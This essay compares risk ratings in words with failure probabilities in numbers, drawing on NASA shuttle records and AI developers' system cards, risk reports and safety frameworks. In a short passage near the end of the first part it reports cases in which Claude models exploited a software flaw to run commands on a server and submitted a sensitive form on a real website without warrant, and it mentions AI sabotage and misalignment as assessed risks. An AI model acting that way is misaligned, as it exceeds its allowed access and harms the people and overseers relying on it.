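# Risk ratings in words and failure probabilities in numbers, in NASA launch records and AI release documents

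## Two ways of recording risk before a release

Before each launch, NASA managers and engineers record how much risk the people in charge are taking. Developers of advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish comparable documents around the release of a model. The term "release documentation" covers both kinds of record, which state and justify the risk of a launch or of a model's deployment.

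Risk estimates in these records are mainly given as numbers or words. An engineer may write "1 in 100", meaning that about one flight in a hundred will end in the loss of the vehicle, while an assessor elsewhere may write "low". Readers can use the engineer's number to calculate that the chance of losing at least one vehicle over 50 flights is about 40 percent, but they can't do this with "low". However, the number may be more precise than the evidence justifies, and "low" may fairly describe what an assessor knows only roughly.

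The best-known dispute over failure probabilities concerns NASA's space shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the probability of losing a vehicle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, as he wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident. AI developers mostly rate risk in words, such as "very low" and "low" in Anthropic's reports.

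### The records in each field

A flight readiness review is a formal meeting shortly before launch at which managers decide whether to proceed despite the remaining risks. Under one NASA launch policy, the NASA Launch Manager chairs this review at the launch site about three days before launch. A launch readiness review follows no later than the day before launch. Officials sign a Certificate of Flight Readiness at the end of that second review, and then hold a final poll. Feynman used the shuttle's review records as evidence because they set out, flight by flight, the arguments for accepting the risk.

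An accepted risk is a known hazard that remains when decision-makers agree to proceed. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), which is in force, treats a decision to proceed at a flight readiness review as accepting risk, even if nobody describes it that way. The responsible manager signs a form that gives the case for the decision, its assumptions and constraints, an evaluation of the total risk and the criteria for accepting it. One named person, not a committee, is accountable. Technical authorities, who are specialists in engineering, safety and health, also sign and state their positions. Any who disagree must send the decision up one level through a formal dissent process. If the mission puts people in danger, the official spokesperson for those people and their supervisors must also consent.

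AI developers record risk across several documents. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets the rules in advance. These frameworks rest largely on capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability that trigger specified safeguards when a model reaches them. Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests, safeguards and risk findings. In a separate risk report, they argue how much catastrophic risk their current models pose. Anthropic publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

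A card and a report differ partly in scope. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally, and weighed its safeguards along with the models' abilities. It covered four dangers: sabotage by AI models inside the organisations that use them, research automated so fast that it destabilises the world, help with known chemical or biological weapons, and help with novel ones. The report is published on a schedule and the card with a release, so a reader who wants to know the risk accepted on a given day may need both. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, for example, the rating of the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) refers back to the August risk report.

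Other developers divide the material differently. The Decoder reported that OpenAI bases its approval decisions on two documents, one on a model's capabilities and one on how well the safeguards work. Google DeepMind (2025) described a process that ends by explicitly determining whether a risk is acceptable. These arrangements are much newer than NASA's and still changing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

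The two fields are becoming more alike in their use of structured arguments about risk. NASA (2025) wants to rely less on compliance with prescribed requirements as grounds for accepting a risk, and more on a written case that the project meets its safety objectives. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly divides its assessment of misalignment into numbered claims that together support a conclusion. This kind of argument can support either a numerical estimate of risk or a rating in words.

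### What a word or a number needs

A categorical rating is a risk or capability level given as a word from an ordered list, such as low, medium or high. The order shows that "high" is worse than "medium", but not whether it is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. A stated probability is a number, or a range of numbers, for the chance of a defined event over a defined period.

NASA's rule defines likelihood as a probability, expressed in either qualitative or quantitative terms. NASA prefers numbers where possible because managers can compare alternatives more easily with them. Units that use categories must define them in a plan beforehand. The rule also calls for an account of the uncertainty in any estimate, since engineers often have to produce numbers with little statistical evidence.

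A risk rating in words or a failure probability in numbers means little until the writer specifies the event. Losing a spacecraft is different from losing its crew, because the crew may escape. The loss-of-crew probability, which is the estimated chance that a mission kills its crew, can therefore be well below the chance of losing the vehicle.

The period that a risk rating or probability covers also matters. Feynman translated 1 in 100,000 into launching a shuttle every day for 300 years and expecting to lose one, which works only because the figure applies to a single flight. The natural unit is less obvious for an AI model, which stays in use for months or years while the number of its users and their purposes change. "Low" could refer to the week after release, the time until the next report or the model's whole life.

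A risk rating can describe a model with or without its safeguards. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI committed to reporting both, as risk levels before and after mitigation. The two levels can differ widely for the same model, and readers have to guess which one they are seeing if the rating isn't labeled.

The choice of baseline matters for AI risk ratings in a way that it mostly doesn't for rockets. Anthropic distinguishes marginal risk, which is the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems, from absolute risk, which is the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. A company could truthfully rate its marginal risk as low even if the absolute risk were high.

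Deliberate attacks are even harder to rate than equipment failures, because attackers choose when to act. NASA accepts that assessors may not be confident enough to rate the frequency of such attacks even as "high" or "low". It recommends estimating a conditional likelihood instead, which is how likely an attack is to succeed if an attacker of a given type exists. Much of the misuse that AI developers worry about, such as a small group seeking a biological weapon, is also hard to rate for this reason. The same danger can have a conditional probability of 1 in 10 and an overall probability of 1 in 10,000, so a reader who confuses the two will be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

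Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists the ways a system can fail, estimates the chance of each and combines them into a total. Suppose a vehicle has two boosters, each fails independently on 1 flight in 100, and the vehicle is destroyed if either fails. The chance that both work is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, which leaves a chance of loss of 0.0199, about 1 in 50. Feynman's shortcut was to double the rate for one booster, which gives almost the same result. If the crew would survive half of these failures, the loss-of-crew probability from the boosters is about 1 in 100. The total includes only the failures that the analysts thought to list.

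NASA notes that a list of separate risks to a crew may not be enough for some decisions, which need the total probability of loss of crew. Ten independent hazards at 1 in 1,000 each add up to about 1 in 100. If the hazards are only rated "low", assessors can still judge the overall risk and describe it in a word, but they can't calculate a total until someone decides what "low" means in numbers.

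### Capability, likelihood and severity

Risk ratings often mix capability, likelihood and severity. Capability is what a system can do. Likelihood is the chance that a harm happens, which depends on who uses the system, what safeguards are in place and what else has to go wrong. Severity is how bad the harm would be. NASA separates likelihood from severity by describing each risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. This scheme has no separate place for capability, which for an AI model belongs mainly to the scenario, as one of the conditions that make the harm possible.

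OpenAI's current levels rate capability. Its framework, as revised in April 2025, defines "High" as capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and "Critical" as capability that could introduce unprecedented new ones. These definitions include severity but not likelihood. For example, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. This describes what the model can do if someone sets it to the task. The chance that someone will do so and get past the safeguards must be estimated separately.

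Readers easily miss the distinction. Fortune (2025) described the same revision as a policy on models that OpenAI judged to be "high risk" or "critical risk". The mistake is understandable, since OpenAI itself wrote of levels of risk in its 2023 framework.

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 rates both capability and risk in its summary. Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern making known chemical or biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern making novel ones. It also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. A developer can release a more capable model at no greater risk if its safeguards improve enough, and the risk from an unchanged model can rise when a new group of users gets access to it.

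An overall risk rating can combine judgments that were made separately. In its February report, Anthropic discussed the likelihood and magnitude of the sabotage threat under different headings and gave capabilities and safeguards their own rows in a summary table, but the table ends with one overall rating for each danger. A reader cannot tell from that rating alone whether it means a remote chance of enormous harm or a larger chance of smaller harm. The rating can also reflect uncertainty. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it had changed a rating from "very low" to "low" because it was more uncertain after recent incidents.

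### Where the formats overlap

A number can serve as a category, just as a rating in words does. NASA officials once argued that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If they meant that it ought to be, the phrase expressed a standard or a conviction, and "very safe" would have conveyed as much. Even an exact-looking figure can serve as a category if the person who writes it has made no calculation and would not change it in response to evidence.

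A category can also stand for a range of probabilities, for example if a project's plan defines "low" as a chance below 1 in 1,000 per mission. Similarly, a footnote to Anthropic's February report gave 50 percent or more as an illustrative value for a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. This increase is proportional, so a 50 percent increase would raise a chance of 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, and a chance of 1 in 10 to 1.5 in 10. The footnote does not specify the starting probability.

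Some numbers in risk documents are not probabilities. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether there has been a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. Staff can in principle measure this doubling, but it is not an estimate of the chance of harm. A risk statement can also combine two probabilities. In an example from NASA, a launch vehicle should have a reliability above 99 percent at 90 percent confidence, meaning that assessors should be 90 percent sure the vehicle works more than 99 percent of the time.

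### The two tests

Because there is no sharp line between ratings in words and probabilities in numbers, whether a file contains numbers says little about its quality as a record. Two other tests are more useful and apply to both formats.

A record passes the disagreement test if two people who disagree would write different things in it. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of failure at 1 in 200 and a manager puts it at 1 in 2,000. If "low" means anything below 1 in 100, both will write "low", and the record won't show that their estimates differ tenfold. Categories can also make similar estimates look different, since 1 in 99 and 1 in 101 fall on opposite sides of the line. Numbers help only if the organisation records each expert's estimate. Averaging the estimates, or filing only the most senior person's, can hide a dispute. One remedy is elicitation, a structured way of asking people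 for their probability estimates, usually separately and before discussion. A record can also show disagreement without any estimates, as when one of NASA's technical authorities withholds concurrence.

The checking test is whether a later reader can tell what the decision-makers accepted, who they were, what evidence they had, and whether events supported their judgment. The first three depend more on record-keeping than on whether the risk is stated in words or numbers. NASA requires its units to keep old versions of their risk information retrievable and to review, at set intervals, the assumptions behind each accepted risk. A later reader would learn more from a signed form with a "low" rating, a definition of "low" and a list of assumptions than from an unsigned "1 in 100" with no source.

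Numbers seem to have an advantage over words when an estimate is compared with events, because they allow a check of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. This check is slow for rare disasters. A flight has a 99 percent chance of being safe if the risk is 1 in 100 and a 99.999 percent chance if the risk is 1 in 100,000, so one safe flight barely helps to choose between the two estimates. Feynman pointed out that a truly tiny risk would produce only a string of perfect flights, from which nobody could derive a precise figure. He added that a larger risk should lead to troubles and near failures within a reasonable number of flights.

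Those lesser events are precursors, which are failures or near misses that carry information about the chance of a catastrophe. On the shuttle, they included hot gas eroding the rubber seals in the booster joints on flights that landed safely. AI developers have begun to publish incidents that may be similarly informative. In October 2026, Anthropic described cases in which its Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have. The effects in the world were minimal. A reader can use such a case to check an earlier rating of "low" only if they know what the assessors expected to see if that rating was right.

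## Where the shuttle's 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 came from

Feynman reported estimates of the shuttle's failure probability ranging from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The 1 in 100 figure was based on counts of past rocket failures. The 1 in 100,000 figure appears in a 1985 NASA safety study, where a table converted a verbal risk level into a number. NASA managers also gave this figure when people outside management asked them for a probability. Neither figure came from NASA's ordinary launch preparations. The agency had turned away from such estimates during the Apollo programme.

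### Apollo and the preference for "engineering judgment"

In the Apollo years, NASA hired General Electric to do a full probabilistic risk assessment of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely. General Electric put the chance of success at less than 5 percent. Haggai Cohen, then NASA's deputy chief engineer, recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) that the NASA Administrator felt the numbers "could do irreparable harm" if they became public, and that he ended the work. Cohen said NASA then deliberately stayed away from numerical risk assessment.

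Another Apollo calculation was nearly as grim. According to Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, the team that settled the system's overall design expected 30 astronauts to die before three came home, even assuming that every element would work at least as well as anything built before. With crews of three, that is ten crews lost for each one returned, a success rate of about 9 percent.

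Apollo then landed on the moon in six of seven attempts. If the chance of success had been 5 percent each time, the odds of doing that well would have been about 1 in 10 million, so the estimate was badly wrong for the programme as NASA flew it. Jones credits the success to an intense effort to remove risk, prompted by the early fears, and argues that NASA drew the wrong lesson when it treated the calculations as needless pessimism. The estimate may have been sound for the early design and out of date by launch, or it may have been wrong from the start. NASA could no longer tell which, because it stopped the calculations instead of updating them as the design improved.

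Will Willoughby, who headed reliability and safety for Apollo, was glad that the statistics were dropped. He held that engineers reduce risk through attention to design. A test shows how a part behaves under particular conditions, he said, and real conditions may differ, so the result can give engineers a false sense of security or insecurity. The Challenger accident supports his argument. Feynman (1987) noted in a lecture on the investigation that Challenger flew at 29 degrees Fahrenheit, while the coldest earlier launch had been at 53. A failure rate drawn from the warmer launches would have been a poor guide to a launch at 29 degrees.

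NASA relied on failure modes and effects analysis instead of probabilities. In this method, engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out the worst result. They classed a failure as Criticality 1 if it threatened the crew or the vehicle, Criticality 2 if it threatened the mission, and Criticality 3 if it did neither. The classes rank severity but not likelihood, so a part that fails on 1 flight in 50 belongs in the same class as one that fails on 1 flight in 10 million if both failures could destroy the shuttle. Cohen said that NASA calculated probabilities only for individual failure modes, when it had to justify accepting a single point of failure.

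The policy carried over to the shuttle. Authors at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote in 1985 that the programme had decided early on not to use probability numbers in design, because the testing needed to verify them was impractical. They added that standard failure rates had proved pessimistic for crewed spacecraft, whose contractors had to meet stricter safety and quality requirements. The shuttle programme relied instead on "engineering judgment", supported by documented controls on design and manufacture.

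The objection about testing is a good one for very small risks. To be 95 percent confident that a vehicle fails less than once in 100,000 flights, engineers would need about 300,000 flights in a row without a failure. For a limit of 1 in 100, they would still need about 300, and the shuttle had made 24 before Challenger's last flight. But NASA passed up data that it could have collected. It kept no running-time indicators on shuttle components, although the Johnson authors thought it possible to estimate running time fairly accurately. George Rodney, NASA's head of safety after the accident, told IEEE Spectrum that such data was not hard to get but was expensive and "a big bookkeeping problem". His deputy, James Ehl, said that 28 flights had not produced 28 flights' worth of data, because NASA certified its components and then stopped measuring them.

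### Plutonium and the booster estimates

NASA had to produce probabilities again when it planned to launch plutonium on the shuttle. The Galileo probe to Jupiter would get its electricity from a plutonium-fuelled generator. A presidential directive required the President or the director of the White House science office to examine the safety of any such launch before approving it. The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, with members from NASA, the Department of Energy and the Department of Defense, had to estimate the probability that a launch accident would scatter plutonium into the atmosphere.

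The panel needed probabilities as well as a severity class, because the chance of a release is the chance of a launch accident multiplied by the chance that such an accident breaks the generator open. For Galileo's final safety report, NASA supplied the designs and accident scenarios and the Energy Department assessed the risk, according to a paper in *Space Solar Power Review* (1989). An Air Force report called the shuttle and its planned Centaur upper stage a "veritable bomb", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Launch of Deep-Space Payloads in Limbo* (1987). That phrase conveys how bad an explosion would be, but not how likely.

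The J. H. Wiggins Company published the first study for Galileo in three volumes between 1979 and 1982. It found that the greatest danger came from the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters. Other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically at rates between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34. The Space Shuttle Range Safety Ad Hoc Committee, which oversaw the contract, decided that these rates were too high for the shuttle because they included motors developed 10 to 20 years earlier. It chose to assume a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for each booster. It also asked for a second figure of 1 in 10,000, on the grounds that these motors had unique improvements in design and manufacture to make them fit to carry people.

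Wiggins estimated the overall risk of losing the shuttle and its payload during launch at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the same range as the committee's assumptions. This estimate can only have been approximate, because two boosters with a risk of 1 in 1,000 each give a combined risk of about 1 in 500, without counting the engines or other systems.

The committee had reason to go below the historical rate, because newer motors may well be safer than old ones. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is 17 to 29 times lower than the historical rates, and 1 in 10,000 is ten times lower again, but neither reduction came from a measurement of how much the improvements had helped.

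The Wiggins study was still useful because it recorded the historical rates, the assumed figures, the committee that had chosen them and the committee's reasons. Later readers could tell which figures came from evidence and which were assumed. William Colglazier and Robert Weatherwax reviewed the work in a 1983 study that Teledyne Energy Systems carried out for the Air Force Weapons Laboratory. They wrote that Wiggins had presented launch data from Navy, Air Force and NASA programmes, disregarded it, and assigned risk levels arbitrarily, "apparently per sponsor direction". After reanalysing the data, they concluded that the boosters' track record suggested a failure rate of around 1 in 100, which was still lower than the rates Wiggins had cited.

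### How "remote" became 1 in 100,000

NASA's own safety study for Galileo, which the Johnson Space Center published in 1985, contains the figure of 1 in 100,000. The study gives a probability level to each failure mode in a set of worksheets. It assigns level 2 to a fracture of the booster's case or of the joints between its sections, a failure similar to the one that destroyed Challenger in January 1986. A separate table defines level 2 as "remote", meaning a hazard so improbable that people could plan as though it would never happen, and gives its probability as 1 in 100,000.

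The analysts judged that a fractured joint was a remote hazard, and the table converted "remote" into 1 in 100,000. If the table had paired "remote" with 1 in 5,000, the same judgment would have led them to publish a risk 20 times higher. The number looks much more informative than the word, but it was based on no more evidence.

The definition of "remote" also allowed readers to assume that the hazard would not occur, which is reasonable only if the number is right. NASA once promised 60 shuttle flights a year, or 600 in a decade. The chance of at least one such failure over that decade would be 0.6 percent if the risk per flight were 1 in 100,000, but over 99 percent if it were 1 in 100.

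The Johnson figure covered one kind of failure, whereas Feynman's range concerned the loss of the whole vehicle. A shuttle can be dangerous even if each hazard is remote. In June 1986, the former astronaut Donald Slayton mentioned 800 items on the shuttle's critical list in testimony published in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986). If each item had a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the vehicle per flight, and the failures were independent, the total risk would be about 1 in 125. This is only an illustration, because the items were not all equally likely to fail or equally dangerous. But an engineer could have accepted a rating of "remote" on every worksheet and still expected to lose about one shuttle in a hundred flights.

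Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, applied the same figure to the boosters as a whole. He testified about the plutonium launches to two House subcommittees on 4 March 1986, five weeks after the accident. The nuclear safety panel had put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000. Silveira called a number of that size "probably a little pessimistic" and said the actual risk would be 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". When asked how NASA had deduced this, he said it had used engineering judgment in reviewing the design, because it did not feel it had a statistical database to work from.

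A factor of a hundred is more than "a little", and Silveira's answer also treated two different quantities as one. A design objective is the failure rate that engineers aim for, while an estimate has to allow for the chance that they have missed it. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director of launch vehicles, told IEEE Spectrum that some people at NASA had begun "to confuse desire with reality", and had assessed risk by what seemed acceptable without verifying the assessment. That desire was already present in 1969, when a NASA task group wrote that the shuttle should be as safe as a commercial jet. In the early 1970s, the agency had to persuade a sceptical President, Congress and budget office that flying it would be routine.

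The disagreement over the boosters began before the accident. Members of the nuclear panel said they had studied the question repeatedly since at least 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* (1986). Their estimate drew on work by three risk analysts, who had used the failure rates of 1,903 earlier solid-rocket launches. Silveira objected that these calculations ignored advances in rocket design and the safety margins built into crewed rockets. He said similar estimates for Apollo had been "so pessimistic that we threw away the study". Colonel John Joyce, the Pentagon's member of the panel, said the group "couldn't stretch the historical data" to reach NASA's figure.

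Witnesses from both sides told the subcommittees that they differed over mathematical judgment, not actual safety. The two are hard to separate when the White House uses the estimates to decide whether a launch may go ahead. Stating the risk in numbers had made the gap between the two sides plain to everyone involved, but there was not yet a record that anyone else could read. Leven Gray, another of the panel's chairmen, said that they had not written their report because the issue was still open.

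### Ullian's count of failed rockets

The figure of 1 in 100 comes mostly from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who protected people on the ground during launches. He had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges so that controllers could destroy it if it was falling towards a city. Feynman recounted in his lecture that senior NASA officials told Ullian to leave the charges off, saying the shuttle was so safe that they would never be needed.

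Ullian found that of nearly 2,900 previous solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. That count included the first few flights of new rockets, when engineers are still finding and fixing design mistakes, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 might be more reasonable for mature rockets. He thought special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach with the technology of the time. The shuttle had two boosters, so its rate of booster failure would be double each of these figures.

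These allowances are also judgments, and they are round numbers like those of the committee that oversaw Wiggins. Nobody had measured how much safer careful inspection would make a booster. But the reasoning starts from a count and makes two reductions, each by no more than about a factor of two, so a reader who finds either one too generous or too strict can replace it and recalculate. A reader can't do this with NASA's 1 in 100,000, because it had no starting count and no steps.

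Ullian put the danger at about 1 in 100, which he thought was high enough to justify the charges. The officials answered that it was 1 in 100,000. The difference mattered to the decision, because charges that could save a city are much harder to justify at the lower figure.

In the Johnson study, NASA officials argued that the figures in the historical record came from uncrewed rockets, and that a history of very successful crewed missions had led NASA to use engineering judgment instead of numerical probability. Feynman found this inconsistent because NASA was using history to justify not calculating from history. He also asked why the managers' judgment differed so much from the engineers' if judgment was the better guide.

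### The written poll on the main engines

The boosters had failed on Challenger's last flight, but the shuttle's three liquid-fuelled main engines had worked perfectly. Feynman wanted to know whether managers and engineers disagreed as much about the engines as they did about the boosters. He went to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and asked to meet engineers without their managers, but managers came anyway. One of them, a middle manager named Lovingood, told him that managers and engineers did not differ in their understanding, and pointed out that he had trained as an engineer himself.

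Feynman then gave each person a piece of paper and asked them to write down the probability that a flight would fail because of the engines. The three engineers answered in different technical terms, but all meant about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote "Cannot quantify", followed by an account of the studies, checks and experience that NASA used to determine reliability.

Feynman pointed out that Lovingood had described how he determined his confidence but hadn't said what it was. Lovingood answered "100 percent" and, seeing the reaction in the room, added "minus epsilon", a mathematician's term for a very small amount. When Feynman asked what epsilon was, Lovingood said 1 in 100,000.

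In this simple form of elicitation, everyone answered in writing before any discussion, so the engineers did not have to contradict a manager aloud. It took a few minutes and revealed a 500-fold difference between the estimates of people who worked on the same engines.

The poll is weaker as evidence of what managers in general believed. It included only one manager, Lovingood, and he gave his number only after Feynman accused him of evading the question, which he denied. "Cannot quantify" may have been his honest opinion. If so, the exchange shows a danger of insisting on numbers, because a person who has no estimate can be pushed into stating one, and readers will then quote it as though he had calculated it. But Lovingood had said "100 percent" a moment earlier, and his written answer gave no hint of that confidence.

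Feynman's appendix to the commission's report gives a fuller set of engine estimates, in which engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers. The Marshall engineers estimated 1 in 300, close to the 1 in 200 in the lecture. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, estimated 1 in 10,000. NASA management claimed 1 in 100,000, while an independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Rocketdyne's estimate was therefore closer to management's, which was 10 times lower, than to Marshall's, which was about 33 times higher. The Rocketdyne engineers may have given a lower figure than Marshall's because their company had a reputation to protect, or because they knew things about the engines that others did not, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

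Feynman also made his own estimate. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times. Thirteen of these failures came in the first half of that time and only three in the second, so the engineers were clearly solving problems. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would still bring at least one surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so 250,000 seconds is 500 missions for one engine, and one surprise in that time gives a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The shuttle had three engines, which raises the risk, but it could abort safely on two, and some accidents would affect only one engine. He concluded that the chance of a mission failing because of unknown engine problems was at least about 1 in 500. Known but unsolved problems would add to this.

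The result depends heavily on the guess about surprises. If the failure rate of the second half had continued, there would have been three serious failures in every 250 engine missions, or about 1 in 83, though a serious failure on a test stand would not always have destroyed a shuttle in flight. Readers can make this comparison because Feynman gave the running time, the number of failures and each assumption.

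The shuttle estimates differ in what they cover and how people reached them, as well as in size.

| Estimate | Whose it was | What it covered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 59 to 1 in 34 | Wiggins | Other solid-fuel rockets | Launch history |
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Committee overseeing Wiggins | One shuttle booster | Judgment that newer motors were safer |
| About 1 in 100 | Teledyne | Shuttle boosters | Reanalysis of launch history |
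| 1 in 1,000 | Nuclear safety panel | Booster failure | Analysts' work on 1,903 launches |
| 1 in 100,000 | Johnson Space Center | Fracture of a booster case or joint | Level 2, "remote", converted by a table |
| 1 in 25 | Ullian | Solid-fuel rockets of all ages | 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights |
| 1 in 200 to 1 in 300 | Marshall engineers | Main engines | Opinion |
| 1 in 10,000 | Rocketdyne engineers | Main engines | Opinion |
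| 1 or 2 in 100 | Independent consultant | Main engines | Opinion |
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management | Main engines | Opinion |

The figure of 1 in 100,000 appears for a fractured booster joint or case, for the boosters, for the engines and, in the argument with Ullian, for the shuttle as a whole. These cannot all be right, because if the boosters and the engines each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying the vehicle, the vehicle's risk is at least 1 in 50,000. A calculation would have given different answers for a part and for the whole, so the repetition suggests that managers used the number much as they would have used the word "remote".

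### What the flight readiness records contained

NASA kept files for each launch, separate from the nuclear safety studies. Feynman read the flight readiness records, in which officials argued that the next flight would be safe because earlier flights with damaged booster seals had landed safely.

One of the arguments did contain a number: officials claimed "a safety factor of three". On an earlier flight, 51-C, gas had eroded a seal to one-third of its radius, and in an experiment a seal had failed only when cut as deep as one full radius. Feynman objected that engineers use this term for a part that does its job undamaged with strength to spare. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The seals were not supposed to erode at all. Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion,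 but the data behind it differed from its curve by up to a factor of two in either direction, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. Neither the factor of three nor the model gave a probability of losing the shuttle.

The astronaut John Young told the House Committee on Science and Technology that the seal problem "was presented as acceptable" at the flight readiness review for an earlier mission, 51-E, and that nobody discussed it as a serious problem. He also said that thousands of hours of engineering work went into preparing for a review. During the investigation, Feynman saw a briefing page on the seals that described the lack of a good secondary seal in the joint as "most critical". A later line on the same page said that existing analysis showed it was safe to continue flying. The page gave no estimate of the risk, so a reader had no way to reconcile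 the two statements.

The best evidence on whether NASA had any such estimate on file is a January 1988 report by a National Research Council committee. The committee was set up on the presidential commission's recommendation to examine how NASA assessed shuttle risks. NASA officially defined risk as "the chance (qualitative)" of losing people, systems or property. It acknowledged that it neither formally estimated nor documented these chances, and the committee wrote in the report's chapter *Risk Assessment and Risk Management* (National Academies) that its own reviews confirmed this. Engineers used many quantitative analyses and test results, but the final judgments were qualitative.

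According to the committee, programme rules did not allow a launch with any part whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle, so each such part needed a waiver, and engineers wrote a rationale for keeping it. NASA also wrote rationales for accepted risks, often reusing the text from the waiver. Board chairmen and managers then approved the rationales. These files recorded what NASA had accepted and why, but not how likely anyone thought the failure was. The committee concluded that this left little basis for comparing the shuttle's major risks or for outside agencies to evaluate them.

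The flight readiness records therefore almost certainly did not show the gap between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. It came to light when people outside the shuttle programme's own management needed a number. The nuclear panel needed one for the White House, Ullian needed one to decide on the explosive charges, and Feynman asked for one for his accident investigation. The nuclear rules applied only to launches that carried plutonium, and Challenger's last flight carried none.

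A probability in the file might not have stopped that launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose study of the accident Jones summarises, found that NASA had come to accept alarming signs as normal, which she called "the normalization of deviance". If she is right, officials who regarded eroded seals as normal would probably have written down a very small number, as the Johnson authors did. A probability would have helped only if the file had also included the engineers' estimates or the evidence against the official number.

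The auditors' proposal did part of this. In an appendix, the National Academies committee recommended adding probabilities to NASA's list of critical items, preferably with confidence limits, and documenting the reasons for each probability. Engineers could take many of those reasons from the existing rationales for keeping a part, but they would also have to analyse the facts that suggested a higher probability of failure.

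## What the flight record showed about the estimates

If NASA had filed failure probabilities of both 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 before the shuttle first flew, a later reader could have compared each figure with what happened. The shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost Challenger and its crew on the 25th flight, and Columbia and its crew on the 113th. The reader could calculate how likely this record would be if 1 in 100 were right, and how likely it would be if 1 in 100,000 were right.

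### Safe flights and losses

If every flight carries a 1 in 100 risk of loss and one flight does not affect the next, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.99^24, or 79 percent. Under these assumptions, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 1 − 0.99^25, or 22 percent, and the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is 39 percent. The last figure is 100 percent minus the chance of no loss (26 percent) and the chance of exactly one (35 percent).

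| Event | Chance if the risk is 1 in 100 | Chance if the risk is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 safe flights in a row | 79 percent | Nearly 100 percent |
| At least one loss in 25 flights | 22 percent | 0.025 percent |
| Two or more losses in 135 flights | 39 percent | About 1 in a million |

The 24 safe flights before Challenger's last launch were very weak evidence for management's figure of 1 in 100,000. A run of 24 safe flights is only about 1.27 times as likely if the chance of failure is 1 in 100,000 as it is if the chance is 1 in 100. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely before those flights would have been 56 percent confident in the lower one after them.

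The Challenger accident shifted the odds between the two estimates far more than all the earlier successes had. A run of 24 safe flights followed by a loss is almost 800 times as likely if the probability of failure is 1 in 100 as it is if the probability is 1 in 100,000. Even a reader who first favoured management's figure by 1,000 to 1 would have been close to undecided after the accident. After the full programme of 135 flights and two losses, the same reader would have favoured 1 in 100 by about 260 to 1.

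Counting losses could show that management was wrong, but in 1986 it could not show whether the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right or ten times too optimistic. IEEE Spectrum quoted a National Research Council committee that gave the demonstrated rate in 1987 as one loss in 25 launches, or 4 percent. With only one loss, a standard 95 percent interval around that rate runs from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5. The sequence of 24 successes followed by the loss of Challenger has about a 0.8 percent chance whether the failure rate is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100.

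### The rule of three

Before the first loss, the flight record contains only successes. For such a record, statisticians use the rule of three, which puts the 95 percent upper limit on the failure probability at about 3/n after n flights without a failure. At that limit, n flights would have only a 5 percent chance of all succeeding. If p is the failure probability per flight at the limit, then (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so pn is about 3.

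The 24 flights before Challenger's last give a limit of 3/24, or 1 in 8, so they could rule out only risks higher than that. Columbia's last flight followed 87 safe ones, which give a limit of 1 in 29. The flights alone could not show that the shuttle was much safer than this, so any such claim had to come from engineering analysis.

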